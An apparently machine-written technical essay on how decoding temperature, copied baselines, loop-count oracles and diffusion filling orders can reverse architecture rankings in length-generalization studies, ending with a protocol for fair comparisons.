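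Relative distance alone doesn't solve this problem either, because copying requires looking back further as the string grows. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) proves that a single attention head using only relative position can generalize to longer inputs when it must look back a constant distance, such as one token, but not when that distance grows with the input. The proof covers heads with one clear preferred distance and doesn't apply to heads that match content. An encoding that works for one task may therefore fail at another.

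A test with images reversed the ranking from the diffusion study. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues had Mamba models and transformers reconstruct drawings from small patches, each labelled with its coordinates. Mamba did best with about twice as many patches as in training, but with more than about four times as many it did worse than always predicting the average patch. The transformers levelled off without getting worse, probably because the extra patches brought no unfamiliar coordinates. However, they were tested on shorter sequences because attention takes a lot of computation.

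### Which conclusions hold across tasks

The clearest conclusion is that a transformer's positional encoding strongly affects how far it extrapolates. The effect appears in retrieval, image reconstruction and state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. On the two easiest of its four problem types, where programs only set variables to given values, transformers with rotary encoding worked up to roughly ten times the training length, while those without positional encoding got worse as soon as programs exceeded the training length.

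Neither transformers nor recurrent models are consistently better across these studies. Attention is better for exact recall from a long input, if its positional encoding still works at that length, while suitable recurrent networks are better for tracking a changing state. In the 2026 benchmark, Gated DeltaNet was perfect at every length on three of the four types of problem. On the hardest type, where variables can swap values, the version with negative multipliers generalised to about ten times the training length, but the version without them failed just beyond the training length.

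Hybrids often combine the strengths of both architectures, but in the diffusion study, the hybrid found fewer passkeys than pure Mamba at 2K and 16K.

Success after training on a task also doesn't mean that a model will learn it from ordinary text. The benchmark's hybrids learned the swapping problems when trained on them directly, but a pretrained hybrid with 7 billion parameters scored no better than guessing even on the shortest ones, although its design can in theory solve them at any length.

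## Comparing architectures when decoding differs

Hu and colleagues could hold decoding fixed because every model in their study gave short answers by the same method. In many other comparisons, decoding differs between models, sometimes unavoidably, and this can reverse the ranking of two models even though neither has changed.

### A reversal on 100-token answers

Suppose two models write 100-token answers and choose between two tokens at every step. Model A always ranks the correct token first, with a probability of 0.99. Model B gives the correct token 0.9999 on 80% of the items and fails outright on the other 20%, where it is confident of a wrong answer. The formula for accumulating errors gives these exact-match scores, with 10-token answers for comparison:

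| Decoding | A, 10 tokens | B, 10 tokens | A, 100 tokens | B, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| T = 0.5 | 99.9% | 80.0% | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| T = 1 | 90.4% | 79.9% | 36.6% | 79.2% |

On the longer answers, A leads by 20 points with greedy decoding and is still ahead at T = 0.5. It falls behind at about T = 0.75 and trails by 43 points at T = 1.

Which model is ahead at T = 1 also depends on length. A is ahead for answers of up to 22 tokens, and B is ahead from 23 tokens on. A ranks every token correctly at every length, but a reader who saw the two curves cross in a length test at T = 1 might conclude that A's architecture extrapolates badly.

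The greedy ranking shows which model gives the correct tokens the highest probability on more items, which is usually what a researcher wants to know about an architecture. The rankings at T = 1 and T = 0.5 show which model is more likely to be right when a user draws one sample at that temperature.

Either a lower temperature or voting is enough to fix A's errors, but neither helps B with the 20% of items it hasn't learned. With voting, the most common of 20 samples from A would almost always be right, because at T = 1 its correct answer has a probability of 37% and no single wrong answer has more than 1%.

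### Copied baselines

Researchers often test their own model but copy the baseline's score from an earlier publication. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this the most common way practitioners fool themselves and advises running both models through the same evaluation.

The GSM8K results of Song and colleagues show that mismatched decoding can reverse a ranking. A paper that tested Yi-1.5-6B with greedy decoding (74.5%) and copied the sampled score for Qwen2-7B (72.0%) would report a 2.5-point lead for Yi, although Qwen leads by 9 points when both use greedy decoding.

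A baseline's score may not come from its documented decoding settings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined CyberMetric, a set of cybersecurity questions. CyberMetric's documentation specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and sampling from the 50 most probable tokens, but the released program sets none of these and uses the software's defaults. On the same 500 questions, the model Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the documented settings.

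The audit attributes this gap to the answer format. In its example, the greedy output continued the wording of the instructions and never gave an answer letter, while the sampled output began with one. Correctness changed on 274 questions, with a net gain of 200, so sampling must have turned 237 wrong answers into right ones and 37 right answers into wrong ones.

### Each developer's recommended settings

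Some benchmarks run every model at the temperature its developer recommends. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models on newly written mathematics problems. The Gemini, GPT and GPT-OSS models ran at temperature 1.0, and the Claude, Grok, Qwen3, Kimi and GLM models at 0.6. This makes sense for reasoning models, because greedy decoding can send them into loops, but the scores then reflect both the models and the recommended temperatures.

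The choice of score can matter too. Son and colleagues sampled three answers per problem and reported the average accuracy as well as the share of problems with at least one correct answer. These are the results of two models on the easier set of 702 problems:

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.6 | 70.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.0 | 67.1% | 78.5% |

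A higher temperature makes the three attempts more varied, which can raise the last score, so temperature may explain part of GPT-5-Mini's recovery. The table can't show how much, because neither model ran at both temperatures. GPT-5-Mini's final lead of 0.6 points is too small to count as a reversal.

The output limit had a clearer effect. On the harder set, Qwen3-235B solved 15.0% of problems at least once in three attempts with its default limit, and 22.4% with a context of 81,920 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% with its default settings, so giving only Qwen3-235B the larger context puts it ahead. With the same context and a higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B reached 29.7%.

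Evaluators sometimes base the settings for every model on what the least adjustable one allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of skill with office software, ran every model at a temperature of 1.0 because users can't change the temperature of GPT-5.5. The settings were identical, but they weren't chosen to suit the comparison.

### Tuning the temperature for one model only

Researchers may try several temperatures for their own model and leave the baseline at its default. How much this tuning improves the score depends on the model. In *3DCodeBench*, the scores of Gemini 3 Flash Lite peaked sharply at 0.7 and got worse above 1.0, while those of Gemini 3 Pro stayed about the same from 0 to 1.5. Tuning the temperature only for Flash Lite could therefore narrow the gap between the two models.

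Tuning on the test items also raises a score through luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of five temperatures, and a researcher tests each temperature on a separate sample of 100 items. The highest of the five scores will be about 56% on average. Using the same items at every temperature reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because each run still samples its answers at random. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) drew ten answers per law question from each of five set-ups based on Qwen3-8B, at a temperature of 1.0. In 11.6% of question and set-up pairs, the ten answers included both right and wrong ones.

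### The number of loops in looped transformers

Some architectures need choices at test time that others don't have. A looped transformer, for example, needs a rule for how many times to apply its block of layers. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained looped models on problems of fewer than 20 symbols, with as many loops as the problem had symbols. They considered two rules for the test:

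- **Oracle:** use the same number of loops per symbol as in training.
- **Maximum confidence:** record the greedy output after every loop, up to some maximum, and keep the one in which the model is most confident.

For an output of n tokens, the second rule chooses the number of loops t that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i log p_t(i)

where p_t(i) is the probability of the top token at position i after t loops. If the top tokens each have a probability of 0.70 after eight loops, 0.99 after nine and 0.95 after ten, the model stops at nine. The rule doesn't use the correct answer, so it can also pick a wrong output that the model is confident about.

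In the main results, which use the oracle, looped models solved parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40 bits and did better than ordinary transformers on all the tasks. The oracle reveals little about the answer, because counting the input symbols doesn't require knowing it.

Maximum confidence also worked well when Fan and colleagues chose one number of loops for all test items of the same length. Choosing separately for each item worked almost as well on addition and copying, where the output settles once the problem is solved, but less well on tasks such as parity, where the output keeps changing.

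Kuo and colleagues use a much more generous oracle in their main measure. It tries every number of loops from 1 to n + 2, where n is the length of the problem, and uses the correct answer to pick the best. A looped model therefore gets 62 chances at a 60-digit sum, while an ordinary transformer gets one. On a yes-or-no task such as parity, this oracle would give a perfect score to any model whose answer to each problem changed at least once as the number of loops varied.

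The paper also reports accuracy with stopping rules that don't use the answer. The table compares copying accuracy, averaged over lengths of 20 to 60, for four ways of setting the number of loops in training. The last column is the oracle score minus the published gap.

| Loops in training | Oracle | Real stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Equal to the length | 68.7% | 43.8% |
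| The length plus a random number from −5 to 5 | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 43.2% | 41.3% |

Matching the number of loops to the length came first by 13 points under the oracle, but scored 11 points below the randomised version under a real stopping rule. Random variation in training made the predictions steadier from one loop to the next, so stopping slightly too early or late did less harm. On the other three tasks, the learned schedule came first under both measures.

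*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) helps explain why the number of loops matters so much. The paper studies two published designs on tasks that apply a series of operations to a starting value. In a model that ties the number of loops to input length, the position that gives the answer held a new intermediate result after every loop. If such a model stops one loop early, it gives the answer to a problem with one fewer operation.

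The other design trains with random numbers of loops, so a tester can choose any number. Its intermediate results moved along the sequence by one or two positions per loop, and their readability could peak and then decline. Stopping too early leaves the calculation unfinished, and running too many loops may damage a finished result. Liang and colleagues warn that the two designs also differ in other ways, so comparing their scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the loop rule.

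### The filling order in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model needs a rule for which blanks to fill first. The order can determine whether greedy decoding succeeds, even if the probability of the whole answer stays the same. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with two options for each. In one order, the correct tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.6, and in the other, 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.36 both times, so sampling at T = 1 gives the right answer 36% of the time in either order. Greedy decoding gets the answer right in the first order but fails in the second, because the wrong option for one token has probability 0.6.

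Yao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*. Under a simple model of how greedy choices go wrong, greedy decoding is most likely to succeed for a fixed total probability when every step has the same probability.

The order can matter more than the architecture. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) compared masked diffusion models with left-to-right models on Sudoku:

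| Model | Order | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | random | 6.9% |
| Diffusion | most clear-cut cell first | 89.5% |
| Left-to-right | no information about a good order | 9.7% |
| Left-to-right | with information about a good order | 87.2% |

The two architectures score within 3 points of each other when both use a poor order or both use a good one. If only one used a good order, it would score about 80 points higher.

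A learned decoding order can improve accuracy further. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a diffusion model with about a billion parameters solved 76.6% of Sudoku puzzles when it filled cells in the order a human expert would use, about 5 points more when it started with the cells it was most confident about, and 91.8% with a learned order. A small extra network trained on 1,000 puzzles produces the learned order, so a fair comparison should count that network as part of the model.

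Yao also tested how filling order interacts with temperature, using LLaDA-2.1-mini, a diffusion model that fills blocks of 32 tokens. The model continued 1,000 passages of web text, filling one token at a time, and Yao measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2 Large. The table gives the medians. Those for random order at T = 0.7 and T = 1 are calculated from the published gaps between the best and worst orders.

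| Order within a block | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 7.56 | 13.1 | 96 |
| Most probable token first | 7.54 | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| Largest margin first | 7.47 | 14.1 | 224 |
| Random | 11.64 | about 30 | about 505 |

With greedy decoding, the margin rule is slightly ahead and only random order differs much from the others. At T = 1, the margin rule's perplexity is more than 20 times higher than that of filling the most probable token first. Yao attributes this to the most-probable-first rule spreading confidence more evenly over the steps, but it isn't clear why the margin rule, which also favours confident positions, doesn't do the same. The results come from one model, and perplexity here measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2, not whether it is correct.

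Yao measured accuracy only with greedy decoding. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the three systematic orders scored between 52.0% and 54.8%, while random order scored 19.6%.

The filling order also affects where the output ends. In one example, a model using the most-probable-first rule had written only three words when it put an end token in the last position of the block. It then filled 17 positions at the end of the block with end tokens before returning to the middle, so the remaining content had to fit in the space left. In a length test, a model could run out of room because of its filling order.

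For a left-to-right model, one gold-prefix pass gives the expected exact match at every temperature. This shortcut doesn't work for diffusion models, because the probability they assign to a text depends on the order in which its tokens are generated. In Yao's experiments, the log-probability of the same 128-token text varied with the order by up to 0.49 per token, which changes the probability of the whole text by a factor of up to about 10^27. An evaluator therefore has to fix the order before computing the expected exact match. If the order depends on the model's own predictions, sampling complete outputs is simplest.

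### Do rankings change in practice?

In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested whether sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are more sensitive to temperature than dense ones. The models had to answer 240 short problems in arithmetic and variable tracking with only a number.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (sparse) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
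| Qwen2.5-3B (dense) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

The ranking of the models never changed. Only OLMoE got worse, by about five problems. Grover attributes the difference to OLMoE's lack of instruction tuning, which the other two models had. But OLMoE also used the fewest parameters per token, and both sparse models ran with compressed weights, so three models are too few to identify the cause. The result is evidence against the idea that sparsity alone makes a model unstable, since Mixtral, the other sparse model, hardly changed.

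Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *QuantEval*, found a similarly stable order of models on 60 tasks that required programming a trading strategy. At a temperature of 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had 65.0% of their programs run successfully, compared with 53.3% for GPT-5. At 0.7, all three figures were lower by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about one task. On the benchmark's questions about finance, temperature changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Kang and colleagues advise against ranking models that are nearly tied.

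*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested five models on 500 mathematics problems, using greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.7. Averaged over the models, two measures of how much written reasoning helps changed by 0.2 and 0.7 points between the two settings, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

Song and colleagues found that switching from greedy decoding to sampling can reverse which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7% with greedy decoding and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5%. With sampling at temperature 1, Qwen2-7B scored 16.1% and Llama-3-8B scored 18.4%. The sampled scores are averages of 16 runs with a standard deviation of less than a point, so sampling noise can't explain Llama's lead. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B led Yi-1.5-6B with greedy decoding but trailed it by 1 point with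 sampling.

These findings are compatible. Kang and colleagues went no higher than a temperature of 0.7 and used top-p sampling, which removes many of the improbable tokens, while Song and colleagues used unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. Rankings are also more reliable when the gaps between models are large. Grover used unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1, but the answers were only a few tokens long and the gaps between models were large.

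None of these studies varied answer length, so they provide little evidence about length tests. In the opening example, A leads on 10-token answers at every temperature in the table, and the ranking reverses only on long answers. *The Communication Bottleneck* varied problem depth and concluded from its temperature sweep that model rankings would probably hold at moderate temperatures. But the sweep covered only one model, so it can't show whether rankings change.

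### Identical settings or each model's best

Using identical settings leaves fewer explanations for a difference in results, but the same temperature can affect models differently because its effect depends on the scale of each model's token scores. Doubling every token score that Model A produces wouldn't change how it ranks tokens, but it would raise the model's result at T = 1 from 36.6% to 99.0%, because it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because doubling the scores doesn't change which token ranks first.

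Comparing each model at its own best decoding settings is closer to how people choose a system, and it avoids penalising a model for a setting nobody would use with it. However, a model with more adjustable settings has more chances to benefit from luck, and the comparison is fair only if every model gets the same amount of tuning. Choosing the settings also requires items outside the test set.

For small models on tasks with one right answer, the main comparison should use identical greedy decoding, with results under each model's best settings reported alongside it. For reasoning models that loop under greedy decoding, results under each model's best settings should come first. Those settings should be chosen on separate items, or taken from the developers' recommendations if a search isn't feasible. If the two comparisons rank the models differently, the report should give both rankings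 and the settings used for each.

### A design for the comparison

A researcher who wants to compare architectures on long sequences can proceed as follows:

1. **Rerun every baseline.** Use the same items, prompts, scoring program and output limit for every model. Record the software version, and the attention temperature if a model adjusts it.
2. **Choose settings on short validation items.** These items should have lengths from the training range and stay out of the test. Try the same number of settings for each model, including stopping rules and filling orders, and then keep the chosen settings for all lengths. Decide in advance how to break ties. On 1,000 ten-token items, Model A would get about one more right with greedy decoding than at T = 0.5, which isn't enough to choose between them. The lower temperature is a sensible default when there is only one right answer.
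3. **Run greedy decoding at every length.** Use several training runs per architecture, since differences between seeds can be larger than differences between architectures.
4. **Sweep the temperature at every length.** Values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would be enough for most small models. Left-to-right models need only the gold-prefix pass if each item has a single correct answer. Other models need repeated samples.
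5. **Score with and without a length oracle.** Put the two scores in separate columns, and do the same for an oracle that chooses the number of loops. The score without an oracle should decide which complete system is better.
6. **Count loops and cut-offs separately.** Each output should go into one category: correct, wrong, looping, cut off without a loop, or finished without a readable answer.
7. **Compare item by item.** For each change of decoding, count how many items went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

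The last two steps follow *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which recommends keeping every raw output and recording a reason for each failure. It also suggests reading a small sample of correct, incorrect and unreadable outputs before accepting the total. Reading a sample would probably have caught the missing answer letters in the CyberMetric test.

Finally, the researcher can calculate how much the effect of temperature on the comparison depends on length. Let D be A's accuracy minus B's, in percentage points. The interaction between architecture, length and temperature is

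[D(long, T = 1) − D(long, greedy)] − [D(short, T = 1) − D(short, greedy)]

In the opening example, with 10 tokens as short and 100 as long, this is

[−42.6 − 20] − [10.5 − 20] = −53.1

Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 therefore reduces A's lead by 53 points more on long answers than on short ones. An interaction near zero would mean that temperature changes A's lead by about the same amount at both lengths. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher can recalculate the interaction many times, each time with a new set of training runs drawn at random from the existing ones.

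A large interaction doesn't prove that a model becomes less certain as sequences get longer. Model A is equally confident at every length, and its lead shrinks only because a longer answer needs more draws. At T = 1, the nth root of A's exact match, where n is the number of tokens, is 0.99 at both lengths (0.904^(1/10) and 0.366^(1/100)). A drop with length would mean that the model had become less reliable per token, though the root is only a rough guide when some items are much harder than others. For example, B's root rises from 0.978 to 0.998 even though its confidence doesn't change either, because the 20% of items that B always gets wrong count for less per token as the answers grow. The margins from the gold-prefix pass avoid this problem because they show directly whether the model's confidence has changed.
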